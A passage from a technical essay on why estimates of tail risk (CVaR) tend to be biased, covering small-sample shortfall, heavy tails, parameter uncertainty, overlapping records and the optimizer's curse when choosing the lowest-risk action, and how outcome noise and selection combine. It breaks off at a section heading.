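The usual 1/n rate does not apply to such costs, because there is no density at the VaR. Russo and Shyamalkumar (2010), in *Bounds for the bias of the empirical CTE*, showed that when the VaR is an isolated value, the bias shrinks either exponentially or only as 1/√n. The table contains both cases. At α = 0.95, the bias of €0.3 million soon disappears with more records. At α = 0.99, where the catastrophe's probability exactly equals the 1% tail, the estimate would still be about €5.6 million too low on average with 5,000 records.

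### Heavy and light tails

Gribkova and colleagues find that heavier tails bring a larger shortfall. That is true of the amount, but heavier tails also raise the CVaR itself. For a Pareto cost, with P(X > x) = x⁻ᵃ for x above 1, a smaller a means a heavier tail. Dividing the leading term by the true CVaR gives

relative bias ≈ −α(a − 1)/(2a²m)

where m = n(1 − α) is the number of records in the tail. In relative terms the bias is worst at a = 2, where it is about 12% with a single tail record, and it shrinks again for heavier tails.

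However, the average is a poor predictor of what an agent will see. The figures below are for 100 records at α = 0.99, so the estimate is the largest record. The exponential distribution is the light-tailed case.

| Cost | Average estimate as share of truth | Median estimate as share of truth | Samples that give too low an estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 93% | 89% | 69% |
| Pareto, a = 3 | 90% | 75% | 74% |
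| Pareto, a = 1.5 | 89% | 43% | 82% |
| Pareto, a = 1.2 | 93% | 23% | 89% |

The average estimate is about equally good in all four rows. In the last row, a few samples containing an enormous value pull the average up, while half of all samples give less than a quarter of the true tail cost. For an agent that draws one sample and acts on it, the median is a better guide to the likely estimate than the average. As with the rare catastrophe, an estimate can have a small average bias and still be far too low in most samples.

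Gribkova and colleagues applied their formula to 2,167 Danish fire insurance losses from 1980 to 1990, a standard heavy-tailed dataset with an a of about 1.4. The estimated CVaR at α = 0.95 is about 24 million kroner, and the estimated bias is about −0.1 million. They describe this as less than 0.05% of the CVaR, although 0.1 out of 24 is about 0.4%. They conclude that insurers can use the estimate with confidence even without a correction. That is reasonable as far as bias is concerned, because more than a hundred losses lie in the tail. But the variance is infinite when a is below 2, and *Estimating the Conditional Tail Expectation in the Case of Heavy-Tailed Losses* (Necir, Rassoul and Zitikis, 2010) points out that the usual normal approximation to the error of an empirical CVaR then fails. We can therefore infer little from the small bias about how far off this one estimate may be.

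### Plugging fitted parameters into a formula

An agent can avoid relying on the few worst records by assuming a family of distributions, fitting its parameters to all the records and computing the tail cost from a formula. This can remove the bias but still leave the agent with too little protection.

Suppose costs are exponential with mean μ. At α = 0.99 the VaR is 4.61μ and the CVaR is 5.61μ. Both are proportional to the mean, so an agent that replaces μ with the average of its records gets unbiased estimates of both. If it has ten records and sets aside the estimated VaR, the next cost nevertheless exceeds the reserve with probability

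(1 + 4.61/10)⁻¹⁰ ≈ 2.3%

instead of 1%. The probability of exceeding a reserve falls steeply at first and then levels off, so a reserve that is too small adds more failures than an equally large error in the other direction prevents. Gerrard and Tsanakas (2011), in *Failure Probability Under Parameter Uncertainty*, showed that uncertainty about parameters raises the expected frequency of failures. For a large class of distributions that includes the lognormal and the Pareto, this frequency does not depend on the true parameters, so an agent can calculate it and set a higher reserve. With ten records of a normal cost, for example, a reserve that fails 1% of the time has to lie 2.96 sample standard deviations above the sample mean, whereas the plug-in formula puts it at 2.33.

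Pitera and Schmidt (2018) account for this effect by calling an estimator unbiased if the risk of the cost minus the estimated reserve is zero. An estimate that equals the CVaR on average generally fails this test, because its error is independent of the next cost and so widens the distribution of the difference, just as outcome noise widens the distribution of recorded costs. In the exponential example, an agent that sets aside its estimated CVaR still faces a tail cost of 1.16μ beyond the reserve, or 21% of the true CVaR. Since the estimate equals the true CVaR on average, this extra risk comes from not knowing the mean.

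### Overlapping records

Banks often have fewer independent records than their sample size suggests. To estimate the risk of ten-day losses from a year of daily prices, they commonly use about 250 overlapping ten-day periods, each sharing nine days with the next. A year contains only about 25 ten-day periods that don't overlap. The shortfall derived above comes from chance variation in the share of records above the VaR, and overlap increases that variation.

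Aichele, Cialenco and colleagues (2026), in *Expected shortfall estimation and capital coverage under overlapping scenarios*, tested six CVaR estimators at α = 0.975 with 250 records. Overlap between scenarios biased the estimates downwards, and heavy tails made this worse. They also used market data on twelve risk factors, such as interest rates and exchange rates, and on 99 share portfolios. For each estimator they calculated the fraction of outcomes, counted from the worst, whose average loss the estimated capital just covered. This fraction should be 2.5%. In the median, overlap roughly doubled it for all six estimators, so the capital was adequate only for a much wider tail, which includes milder losses.

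The six estimators differ mainly in how much weight they give to the worst record. The standard one gives 16% of the weight to each of the six worst records and 4% to the seventh. The most cautious gives almost 30% to the worst record, to allow for losses larger than any on record. Without overlap, the extra weight reduced the bias but made the estimates less accurate overall. With overlap, it reduced the underestimation but did not eliminate it.

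An agent may also fail to notice afterwards that its estimates were too low. *On E-Backtesting* (2026) examines how many observations a test needs to reject a forecaster who understates VaR and CVaR by a constant factor. For extreme value distributions, the test needed large samples in most of the simulated cases to detect even quite large underestimates, especially at α = 0.999. The study tested samples of up to 6,000 observations and recommends larger ones for levels above 0.99.

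## How taking the minimum selects underestimated risk

An agent that takes the action with the lowest estimated tail cost tends to underestimate that action's tail cost, even if each estimate is right on average. Suppose a town is choosing between two flood defences that both have a true tail cost of €20 million, and each estimate is equally likely to be €4 million too high or €4 million too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too low in three cases out of four, and the town then picks a design with a low estimate and reports €16 million. It reports €24 million only if both estimates are too high, so the reported tail cost averages €18 million.

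Smith and Winkler used a similar example in *The optimizer's curse* (2006), which named the effect and gave Gelman's blog post its title. In *Estimation of Downside Risks in Project Portfolio Selection*, Kettunen and Salo (2017) trace the observation back to Brown (1974) and to Harrison and March (1984). Smith and Winkler wrote about values, where the agent takes the highest estimate and is disappointed on average. A commenter on Gelman's post gives a version with costs, in which contractors make errors in their cost estimates and the lowest bidder has very likely underestimated the cost.

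### The proof

Let b be the action with the lowest true tail cost and c the action with the lowest estimate. Then

Ĉ_c − C_c ≤ Ĉ_b − C_c ≤ Ĉ_b − C_b

The first step holds because the agent chose c, so Ĉ_c is at most Ĉ_b. The second holds because b has the lowest true cost, so C_b is at most C_c. The right-hand side is the error in the estimate for b. If that estimate is unbiased, its error averages zero, so the error in the chosen estimate averages zero or less.

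Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives the same proof for values. The proof does not require the errors to be independent, normal or equally large. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that the bias is zero only if the truly best action is certain to be chosen. When several actions tie for best, the bias is zero only if one particular action among them always has the lowest estimate, or ties for it.

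The average underestimate equals the average regret plus the average amount by which the lowest estimate falls below the lowest true tail cost. If the estimates are unbiased, neither part can be negative, so the average regret cannot exceed the average underestimate. In the example with two equal designs, the regret is zero, so the whole €2 million underestimate is an error in the reported number.

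*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the bias from Jensen's inequality, in a form that also covers continuous decisions, such as the height of a dike. The small-sample shortfall came from the same inequality, applied to the reserve t instead of the action. An agent that minimises an estimated CVaR minimises twice, first over reserves for each action and then over actions, and each step lowers the average result. The proof therefore still holds if the estimates are already too low before the agent chooses an action, but it fails if the estimate for the best action is too high on average, which outcome noise can cause.

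These two downward biases also make it harder for an agent to check its own regret. The agent can draw a fresh sample and subtract the lowest estimate in that sample from the estimate for its proposed action. For average costs, this difference overstates the regret on average, so the check is conservative. *Assessing solution quality in risk-averse stochastic programs* (2024) shows that this guarantee disappears for risk measures that, like CVaR, involve a minimisation of their own, because the estimate for the proposed action is then also too low. Removing one bias does not remove the other. *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization* (2024) reports that, for a measure that weights large losses exponentially, an estimator designed to correct the optimizer's curse still understated the true risk.

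### How the bias grows with the number of actions

If all K actions have the same true tail cost and the errors are independent and normal with standard deviation 1, the lowest estimate is too low by the following amounts on average:

| Number of actions K | Average underestimate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,024 | 3.25 |
| 524,288 | 4.73 |

Smith and Winkler give the figures for up to ten actions. The last two figures follow from integrals that Makogin (2016) computed for another purpose in *Simulation paradoxes related to a fractional Brownian motion with small Hurst index*. The figures are proportional to the standard deviation. If the town's estimates have a standard deviation of €5 million, it will on average understate the tail cost of its choice by €4.2 million with three equal designs and by €7.7 million with ten.

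The bias grows slowly with the number of options K, roughly as √(2 ln K) when K is large. The first few options add much of it, so an agent with three options already has more than half the bias of an agent with ten.

The errors add up over many such decisions because each chosen estimate is too low on average. Suppose a hundred towns each choose the design with the lowest estimate from three equally good ones, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of €5 million. A ministry that adds up the hundred chosen estimates will underestimate the total tail cost by about €423 million on average, with a standard deviation of only about €37 million.

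### Two actions with different true costs

For two actions, the bias has an exact formula. Let action 1 have the lower true tail cost, and let δ be the gap between the two. The errors ε₁ and ε₂ are jointly normal with mean zero, standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation ρ. Their difference D = ε₁ − ε₂ then has standard deviation

θ = √(s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂)

The agent wrongly picks action 2 when D exceeds δ. In that case the error in the chosen estimate is ε₂, which equals ε₁ − D. Otherwise it is ε₁. Since ε₁ averages zero, the average underestimate is the average of D, with D counted as zero whenever it is below δ. For a normal D, this is

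average underestimate = θφ(δ/θ)

where φ is the standard normal density. The average regret is δ times the probability of a wrong choice, or δΦ(−δ/θ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With both costs in units of θ, the formulas give:

| Gap δ/θ | Chance of choosing action 2 | Average underestimate | Part that is regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.399 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 0.352 | 0.154 |
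| 1 | 16% | 0.242 | 0.159 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.054 | 0.046 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.004 | 0.004 |

#### A clear gap

The bias is largest when the actions are equally good and almost vanishes once the gap between them is three times θ. Regret, by contrast, is zero when the actions are equally good and peaks at about 0.17θ when the gap is three quarters of θ. At wide gaps the agent rarely chooses the wrong action, but those rare errors account for most of the small bias that remains.

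The dike has a true tail cost of €30 million and the basin €16.5 million, so the difference, δ, is €13.5 million. If the two estimates have independent normal errors, each with a standard deviation of €10 million, the standard deviation of the difference between the estimates, θ, is €14.1 million. The lower estimate then understates the chosen action's true tail cost by €3.6 million on average. Of this, €2.3 million is regret, the average extra true cost from sometimes choosing the dike. If each error has a standard deviation of €5 million instead, the average underestimate falls to less than €0.5 million.

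More data reduces selection bias fastest when the actions' true tail costs differ. With n records per action, the standard deviation of the sampling error usually shrinks as 1/√n. If the true tail costs are equal, the selection bias shrinks at the same rate, which is slower than the 1/n rate of the small-sample shortfall. If they differ by a fixed amount, the selection bias soon shrinks much faster than either rate.

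A clear gap also reduces the bias when there are more than two actions. For three actions whose true values lie Δ apart, with errors of standard deviation 1, *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives a bias of 0.85 for Δ = 0, 0.54 for Δ = 1, 0.21 for Δ = 2 and 0.07 for Δ = 3. The original paper gave 0.22 for Δ = 1 and 0.05 for Δ = 2 because of an error in the simulation. Ben-Haim's notes still reproduce the old figures.

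*A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) proves a related result for values without assuming normal errors. The expected highest estimate is never below the highest true value, and the gap between them is largest when the options are tied and vanishes when one option leads decisively.

#### Unequal noise

Only θ enters the formula, so the average bias does not depend on which of the two estimates is noisier. But the bias comes mainly from the times when the agent picks the noisier action. Clark derived the average of the larger of two normal variables in 1961, and the version of his result in *Expectation Propagation on the Maximum of Correlated Normal Variables* (2009) shows how much each variable contributes. If the errors are independent, each action's share of the bias is proportional to its error variance.

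Suppose two equally good actions have error standard deviations of 3 and 1. The agent picks each half the time. On average, its estimate for the chosen action is 2.3 too low when it picks the noisier one and 0.25 too low when it picks the other.

If many options have noisy estimates, the lowest estimate will usually be one of those. A comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a summary of Smith and Winkler's paper, illustrates this with ten boxes of coins, where someone picks the box with the highest label. One box is accurately labeled 50. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their labels contain large random errors, and the highest of them reads 60. Someone who picks that box expects 60 coins but gets 45, five fewer than the accurately labeled box holds.

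Public rankings of risk have the same weakness. Tu and Gilthorpe (2007), in *The most dangerous hospital or the most dangerous equation?*, reanalysed the mortality ratios of 152 English hospital trusts after a newspaper named the best and the worst. The pattern fitted the rule that results vary more by chance in small trusts than large ones. A patient who picks the trust with the lowest recorded mortality is therefore more likely than the ranking suggests to get a small trust that had a lucky year.

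#### Shared errors

An error that is the same for all actions cancels in the difference D, so it adds nothing to θ or to the selection bias. It still makes the reported number wrong in each case, by as much as it would with only one action.

Smith and Winkler expect errors to be positively correlated in practice. Different plans for an oil field, for example, may all rest on one estimate of how much oil there is. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the bias for K equal actions is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.9 and ten actions, the bias is 0.49 instead of 1.54. Engineers can create such correlation by running every design through the same simulated floods.

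Negative correlation between the estimation errors makes the bias worse. If the estimates for the two €20 million designs are always off by €4 million in opposite directions, the town reports €16 million every time.

### Clean records among many actions

Selection does the most harm when the records contain few catastrophes or none. An action with a 1% chance of a €100 million catastrophe has about a 60% chance of a clean record over 50 independent trials. Suppose an agent has ten such actions, each with its own 50 trials. On average six of the records are clean, and the probability that at least one is clean is

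1 − (1 − 0.605)¹⁰ ≈ 99.99%

The agent picks an action with no recorded losses and estimates its tail cost as zero. At α = 0.95 the true tail cost is €20 million. The estimate for a single action averaged €19.7 million, so nearly all of the underestimate comes from selection. At α = 0.99 the true tail cost is €100 million and the estimate for a single action averaged €39.5 million, so the small-sample shortfall accounts for about €60 million of the underestimate and selection for the other €40 million.

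Since the ten actions are equally dangerous, the regret is zero. Now suppose one of the ten is perfectly safe. Its record is always clean, but on average so are the records of between five and six of the other nine. If the agent chooses at random among the actions with clean records, it picks the safe one only 17% of the time. At α = 0.95 its average regret is €16.7 million. The agent's estimate of zero equals the lowest true tail cost available, so its regret is the full amount by which it underestimates the chosen action's tail cost.

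As the number of actions grows, the agent needs more trials of each to avoid clean records, meaning records with no catastrophes. To have a 95% chance that none of K actions with catastrophe rate p has a clean record, it needs about (3 + ln K)/p trials of each. At p = 1%, this is about 300 trials for a single action, 530 for each of ten actions, and 760 for each of a hundred.

If the agent has tested some actions less than others, it will favour those actions. Suppose action A has a catastrophe rate of 1% and 10 trials, while action B has a rate of 0.5% and 500 trials. The chance of seeing no catastrophes is 90% for A and only 8% for B. In 83% of cases A has a clean record and B does not, so the agent picks A even though its catastrophe rate is twice B's.

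### How the shape of the errors matters

Taking the minimum tends to select estimates with large downward errors, so how fast the bias grows with K depends on the lower tail of the error distribution. The figures below are average underestimates for equally good actions with independent errors. All four error distributions have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Error distribution | K = 3 | K = 10 | K = 100 | K = 1,000 |
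|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.87 | 1.42 | 1.70 | 1.73 |
| Normal | 0.85 | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 |
| Laplace (exponential tails) | 0.80 | 1.58 | 3.18 | 4.80 |
| Pareto lower tail, a = 3 | 0.61 | 1.67 | 5.53 | 13.9 |

With three actions, the heaviest lower tail gives the smallest bias, because three estimates rarely include one of its large downward errors. With ten or more, the order reverses, and the heaviest tail gives the largest bias. As the number of actions K increases, the bias levels off for uniform errors, grows like ln K for exponential tails and grows like K^(1/a) for a Pareto tail with index a. An agent that knows only the standard deviation of its errors can therefore infer little about the bias when it chooses among a thousand actions.

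Occasional blunders give the distribution of cost estimates a heavy lower tail. Suppose engineers have an independent 1% chance of overlooking a major failure mode in each design, and that any such oversight makes the design's estimated tail cost lower than that of every correctly assessed design. If the town compares a hundred designs, there is a 63% chance that at least one has such an oversight, in which case the town will choose a design with an oversight.

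If costs cannot be negative, an estimate can be too low by at most the true tail cost. With the ten actions and 50 trials each, the bias has almost reached this limit, so a thousand more actions of the same kind could hardly increase it.

Estimates of heavy-tailed costs also have mostly overestimates among their extreme errors, and taking the minimum does not select these. With 100 records of a Pareto cost with a = 1.5, the median estimate at α = 0.99 was 43% of the true tail cost for a single action. The median of the lowest estimate was 17% with ten equally risky actions and 12% with a hundred, so the understatement was already severe with ten actions and grew only slightly after that. An agent that maximised a heavy-tailed payoff would select the extreme overestimates instead, and its bias would keep growing as the number of actions increased.

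### Selecting by value or by a risk limit

An agent can underestimate an action's tail cost even if it did not choose the action for its low risk. Kettunen and Salo consider an organisation that funds the projects with the highest estimated value, then estimates a low percentile of their total value as a measure of downside risk. The organisation tends to choose projects whose value it has overestimated. It bases the percentile on these inflated values, so it underestimates the risk, even if its estimate for each project was unbiased before selection.

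A limit on estimated risk is another form of selection. Kettunen and Salo found that tighter limits reduce the true risk but can reduce the estimated risk even more. To see how a limit can add to the bias, suppose a design has a true tail cost of €20 million and an estimate that is equally likely to be €16 million or €24 million. A town that accepts any estimate below €25 million always builds the design, and the estimates are right on average. If the town lowers the limit to €18 million, it builds the design only when the estimate is €16 million, which is €4 million below the true tail cost.

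This kind of selection may help explain why public works so often exceed their budgets. *Optimism bias in project appraisal* (2013) notes that planners have, on average, underestimated the costs of transport projects, and that many see this as a sign of dishonesty. The paper examines whether selection could be the cause instead, since projects with low cost estimates are more likely to go ahead. It also defends cost-benefit analysis as a useful way to choose projects even when the figures are very uncertain.

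### Would a correct Bayesian be immune?

One objection is that the bias comes from taking raw estimates at face value, and that an agent which applied Bayes' rule correctly would not have it. Smith and Winkler agree, and recommend this as the remedy. The agent starts from a prior distribution of true tail costs and a model of its errors. It then compares the posterior means

mᵢ = E[Cᵢ | all estimates]

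which typically lie closer to the prior mean than the raw estimates do. The agent's choice c depends only on the estimates. Given those estimates, the true tail cost of c therefore averages m_c by definition, and the bias is zero. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* adds that choosing by posterior means also gives an average true result at least as good as choosing by the raw estimates.

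This doesn't contradict the theorem, which averages over the errors with the true costs held fixed. The Bayesian result instead averages over the possible true costs given the estimates. It depends on the prior matching how true costs vary across the agent's decisions, and on the error model being right, including any correlations and inflation. Kettunen and Salo's version requires the agent to know the means and covariances of the true values and the covariances of the errors, which they suggest taking from past decisions or from experts.

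The correction depends on how well the prior matches the true spread of costs. A very flat prior leaves the estimates almost unchanged, so the agent chooses and reports as it would without Bayes' rule. If true costs are spread that widely, there is little bias to correct, because the gaps between actions are large compared with the errors. But if the actions are equally good, the full bias remains. With ten equally good actions and errors of standard deviation 1, a flat prior leaves the chosen action's cost underestimated by 1.54. A prior centred on the right value with a standard deviation of 1 halves this to 0.77. A prior that is too narrow makes the chosen action look more dangerous than it is.

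When an action's record contains no catastrophes, its estimated risk depends even more on the prior. Suppose an agent has seen 50 trials of an action without a catastrophe. If it initially considered every catastrophe rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, its posterior mean is 1.9%. If it initially believed that half of all actions are perfectly safe and the other half have a catastrophe rate of 1%, its posterior mean is 0.38%. With either prior, the agent applies Bayes' rule correctly to the same data, but it expects five times as many catastrophes with the first, and the 50 trials cannot establish which prior is right.

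## Which bias prevails under which noise

Outcome noise raises the reported tail cost and selection lowers it, so the sign of the net bias depends on which effect is larger. With many records, few close competitors and little action-wide error, the agent overestimates the tail cost of its choice. With few records, many similar actions or a sizeable action-wide error, it usually underestimates that cost. The formulas for the three biases come from published work, but we combined them ourselves and calculated the numbers in the examples below.

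### An exact identity

Let b again be the action with the lowest true tail cost and c the one with the lowest estimate. In every single case,

Ĉ_c − C_c = (Ĉ_b − C_b) − (Ĉ_b − Ĉ_c) − (C_c − C_b)

because the terms in b cancel on the right-hand side. Averaging over many repetitions gives

net bias = bias of the estimate for b − average gap between the estimates for b and c − average regret

Neither the gap nor the regret can be negative, the gap because c has the lowest estimate. The net bias is therefore positive only if the estimate for the truly best action is too high on average by more than the gap and the regret combined. Inflation raises this average error, and the small-sample shortfall lowers it. The identity holds for any distribution of costs and errors, even when the errors depend on one another.

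The town estimates tail costs of 30 for the dike and 34 for the basin, while the true tail costs are 30 and 16.5. The basin is the better design, but because its estimate is 17.5 too high, the town chooses the dike, whose estimate is accurate, and incurs a regret of 13.5. The error in the chosen estimate is the basin's error minus the gap between the two estimates, minus the regret, or 17.5 − 4 − 13.5 = 0.

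If every recorded cost is accurate, the first term cannot be positive for the usual CVaR estimate, so the net bias cannot be positive either. *Assessing solution quality in risk-averse stochastic programs* describes a different estimate, for which the first term can be positive even without noise. The agent fits the reserve t in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula to one sample and calculates the cost of that reserve from another. The fitted reserve is at best as good as the ideal one, so the estimate is, on average, either exactly right or too high.

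### Three biases in one example

Suppose each action's true cost is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so every action has a true tail cost of 2.06 at α = 0.95. The agent has 190 independent records of each action, each with normal outcome noise of standard deviation 0.5, so the recorded costs have a standard deviation of 1.118. The formulas from the earlier sections give an inflation of +0.243 and a small-sample shortfall of −0.027.

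The selection bias depends on how much the estimates vary. Gribkova and colleagues show that the error of an estimated CVaR splits exactly into two parts. The first part is the average of the records after every record below the VaR is replaced with the VaR, minus the expected value of that average, all divided by 1 − α. This part is zero on average. The second part is never positive, and its average is the small-sample shortfall. For normal costs at α = 0.95, the first part has a standard deviation of about 2.47/√n times that of the recorded costs, which is 0.20 in the example. The selection bias comes mainly from this variation. With the sizes from the previous section, selection lowers the chosen estimate by 0.169 for three actions, 0.308 for ten and 0.501 for a hundred.

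For three actions, the net bias is therefore

0.243 − 0.027 − 0.169 = +0.047

It is about −0.09 for ten actions and about −0.29 for a hundred. The table adds larger samples and a last column in which each action also has an independent, normally distributed action-wide error with standard deviation 0.2.

| Number of actions | 190 records each | 1,900 records each | 19,000 records each | 19,000 records and action-wide error |
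|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.22 | +0.24 | +0.24 | +0.24 |
| 3 | +0.05 | +0.19 | +0.23 | +0.07 |
| 10 | −0.09 | +0.14 | +0.21 | −0.07 |
| 100 | −0.29 | +0.08 | +0.19 | −0.26 |

These figures are based on a normal distribution of estimates. With 190 records, the actual distribution has a slightly longer upper tail, so very low estimates are a little rarer than under a normal distribution. Allowing for this moves the figure for a hundred actions to roughly −0.26 and hardly changes the others.

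The example also assumes that all actions are equally good, which maximizes the selection bias for a given number of actions and a given spread of independent errors. Any differences in true tail cost reduce the selection bias and so raise the net bias. If three actions have true tail costs 0.2 apart, which is one standard deviation of the estimates, the selection bias is 0.11 instead of 0.17, according to the corrected figures in Smith and Winkler. The net bias then rises from +0.05 to +0.11. If only three of an agent's hundred actions are serious contenders, its net bias is nearly the same as if it had only those three.

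### More records, more noise, a more extreme tail

Inflation does not shrink as the number of records n grows. The selection bias among equally good actions shrinks as 1/√n and the small-sample shortfall as 1/n, so collecting more records pushes the net bias upwards. In the example, the net bias turns positive at about 130 records per action with three actions, 340 with ten, 850 with a hundred and 1,400 with a thousand. The threshold rises slowly because the selection bias grows slowly with the number of actions.

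With outcome noise alone and unlimited records, the net bias cannot be negative. Each estimate converges to the action's true tail cost plus the inflation from the noise. The agent picks the action with the lowest estimate, and the error in that estimate is the action's inflation, which is zero or more.

More outcome noise also raises the net bias in the example, even though it makes the estimates more variable. When costs and noise are both normal, noise with standard deviation s scales the recorded costs, and therefore every estimate, by r = √(1 + s²). Without noise, the lowest estimate among ten actions with 190 records each averages 1.76, which is 0.30 below the true value of 2.06. With noise, it averages 1.76r, which exceeds the true value once r is above 1.17, or s above 0.61. The threshold for s is 0.44 with three actions and 0.83 with a hundred.

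A more extreme tail has the opposite effect. If the agent raises α from 0.95 to 0.99 and keeps 190 records per action, only about two lie in each action's tail. The inflation grows from 0.24 to 0.31, but the selection bias and the shortfall grow much more. For three actions, the net bias falls from +0.05 to about −0.1.

#### When extra records do not help

More records cannot remove the selection bias that action-wide error causes. An agent with 19,000 records of each of a hundred actions has a net bias of +0.19, but adding an action-wide error of 0.2 lowers it to −0.26, close to its value with 190 records. With unlimited records, it would still round to −0.26. In the example, the net bias with unlimited records is negative whenever the standard deviation of the action-wide error exceeds 0.29 for three actions, 0.16 for ten or 0.10 for a hundred.

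The shape of the action-wide error distribution also matters. For errors uniformly distributed between −ε and ε, *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) gives the selection bias for K equally good actions as ε(K − 1)/(K + 1). This is always less than ε, so if the inflation exceeds ε, a well-sampled agent will overestimate the tail cost of its choice however many actions it compares. Normal errors are unbounded, so with enough actions the selection bias will exceed any fixed inflation.

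#### Measuring each outcome more accurately

An agent can also reduce the noise in each record, as a bank does when it runs more inner paths per scenario. This lowers the inflation and pushes the net bias down, whereas recording more outcomes pushes it up. The sign of the net bias therefore depends on how the agent divides its effort between the two.

Gordy and Juneja's best split of a large simulation budget between scenarios and inner paths makes the variance of a risk estimate twice its squared bias. The standard deviation is then about 1.41 times the bias, which is the amount by which noise inflates the estimate. When all actions have the same true risk, the selection bias is smaller than this inflation for two actions (0.80 times) but larger for three (1.20 times) and ten (2.18 times).

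Thus, if a bank splits its budget this way for each of several equally risky portfolios and simulates them independently, it will overestimate the risk of the one it chooses when there are two portfolios and underestimate it when there are three or more. A larger budget will not change the direction of this error, because inflation and selection bias both shrink in inverse proportion to the cube root of the budget, and the shortfall shrinks faster. The split is best for estimating the risk of one portfolio, and Gordy and Juneja did not design it for choosing among several.

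### Shared errors and rare errors

Selection bias is smaller when the errors of different actions are positively correlated. In the example with ten actions and 190 records, suppose the agent evaluates all ten under the same simulated conditions, so that every pair of estimates has an error correlation of 0.9. The selection bias falls from 0.31 to 0.10, and the net bias changes from −0.09 to +0.12. The inflation does not change, because it depends on the noise in each action's own records. An agent that compares its options more carefully in this way may therefore begin to overestimate their risk. For the bank with ten portfolios, a correlation above about 0.79 between the estimates would make the net bias positive.

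Rare errors have the opposite effect. Suppose that one record in a thousand is too high by 20, one in a thousand is too low by 20 and all others are exact. This noise has mean zero, and it inflates the CVaR by 0.37 on average. Normal outcome noise with a standard deviation of 0.62 causes the same inflation, but the two kinds of noise lead to very different net biases with 190 records per action:

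| Number of actions | Normal noise | Rare gross errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | +0.16 | −0.14 |
| 10 | +0.01 | −0.28 |

About 83% of the actions have no record that is too high by 20, so their estimates are not inflated. The other 17% have at least one, and each such record adds about 1.9 to the estimate. An agent that takes the minimum almost always picks an action from the first group, so the estimate it reports is rarely inflated. With 19,000 records, every action has around 19 of these errors, which spreads the inflation much more evenly, and the net bias for ten actions becomes clearly positive.

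*Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization* uses simulations to test estimators of entropic risk, a measure that weights large losses exponentially. One estimator, which leaves out each observation in turn when it fits the threshold, overstates the risk on average because a few of its estimates are very high. But it fell below the true risk in more than 75% of 1,000 simulated datasets, each with 10,000 observations. If an agent chose among three equally risky actions using independent estimates of this kind, the lowest estimate would be too low more than 98% of the time, despite the upward bias on average.

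Van Hasselt and colleagues also prove a bound that covers errors of any origin, provided all actions are equally good and the errors add up to zero across them. If C is the mean of the squared errors, the lowest of K cost estimates is too low by at least √(C/(K − 1)). (Their theorem concerns values, where the highest estimate is too high by at least that much.) If the errors have a nonzero average, for example because all the estimates are inflated by the same amount, the bound applies to the deviations from that average. The agent can then overestimate the tail cost of its choice only if the average error exceeds √(V/(K − 1)), where V is the variance of the errors across the actions. Exceeding this threshold is enough only when one error is far above the average and all the others are below it by the same small amount. For most patterns of error, the average has to be higher.

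### The sign for different kinds of noise

The next table lists the usual sign of the net bias for several kinds of error. "Few" and "many" refer to the number of records per action, and the errors have mean zero unless otherwise noted.

| Errors in the records | Few records | Many records |
|---|---|---|
| None | Negative | Close to zero, from below |
| Outcome noise of similar size in every action | Negative with many similar actions, possibly positive with few | Positive |
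| Outcome noise too small to move outcomes across the VaR | Negative | Close to zero |
| Rare gross errors in single records | Negative even with few actions | Positive |
| Independent action-wide error only | Negative | Negative |
| Outcome noise and independent action-wide error | Usually negative | Positive only if the inflation exceeds the selection bias from the action-wide error |
| One error common to all actions | Same as without it, on average | Same as without it, on average |
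| Predicted averages in place of actual costs | Negative | Negative |
| Yes/no labels with more false alarms than real catastrophes | Negative with several similar actions | Positive |

Of the cases in the table, only predicted averages leave the estimate for a single action too low on average no matter how many records there are. A larger sample is missing the same tail, and selecting the action with the lowest estimate lowers the reported number further.

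In the earlier example of catastrophe labels, the true catastrophe rate is 0.1% and the labelled rate is 1.09%. If each catastrophe costs €100 million, the true tail cost at α = 0.95 is €2 million, but the estimate from labelled records approaches €21.8 million with enough records. Suppose an agent compares ten such actions with 50 records each. The chance that at least one action has no flagged case is above 99.9%, so the agent almost always reports a tail cost of zero. With 500 records each, the lowest estimate averages about €9 million, so the agent instead overstates the tail cost, by a factor of more than four.

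### Perceived, actual and optimal risk

In portfolio optimisation, analysts distinguish the chosen portfolio's perceived risk, which is the estimated risk, from its actual risk. The optimal risk is the lowest actual risk of any available portfolio, so the chosen portfolio's actual risk is never below it. Actual risk minus optimal risk is the regret, and the average of perceived minus actual risk is the net bias. Perceived risk may lie below both actual and optimal risk, between them or above both. Perceived risk can exceed actual risk if the estimator is biased upwards or the sample happens to contain unusually bad outcomes.

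All three arrangements occur when an agent chooses between two actions like those in the example, except that the second action's true tail cost is 0.26 higher than the first's. The agent has 190 records of each action, and the outcome noise is the same for both.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Optimal risk | Average perceived risk | Average actual risk | Net bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.06 | 2.02 | 2.10 | −0.08 |
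| 0.25 | 2.06 | 2.08 | 2.10 | −0.02 |
| 0.5 | 2.06 | 2.25 | 2.11 | +0.14 |

Without noise, the agent expects a lower tail cost than any available action can deliver. At a noise level of 0.25, its average estimate is attainable only with the better action, which the agent doesn't always pick. At 0.5, the agent overestimates the risk of its choice by 0.14 on average. It still picks the wrong action slightly more often than it does without noise, in 18% of cases rather than 15%, because the noise makes its estimates more variable.

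A positive net bias therefore doesn't show that the choice is safe, or even that the agent will usually overestimate the risk. With three equally good actions, 190 records for each and noise of 0.5, the net bias is +0.05, but the reported tail cost is still too low in 36% of cases. An agent that set aside its estimate as a reserve would then have less than the true tail cost.

### How inflation changes the ranking

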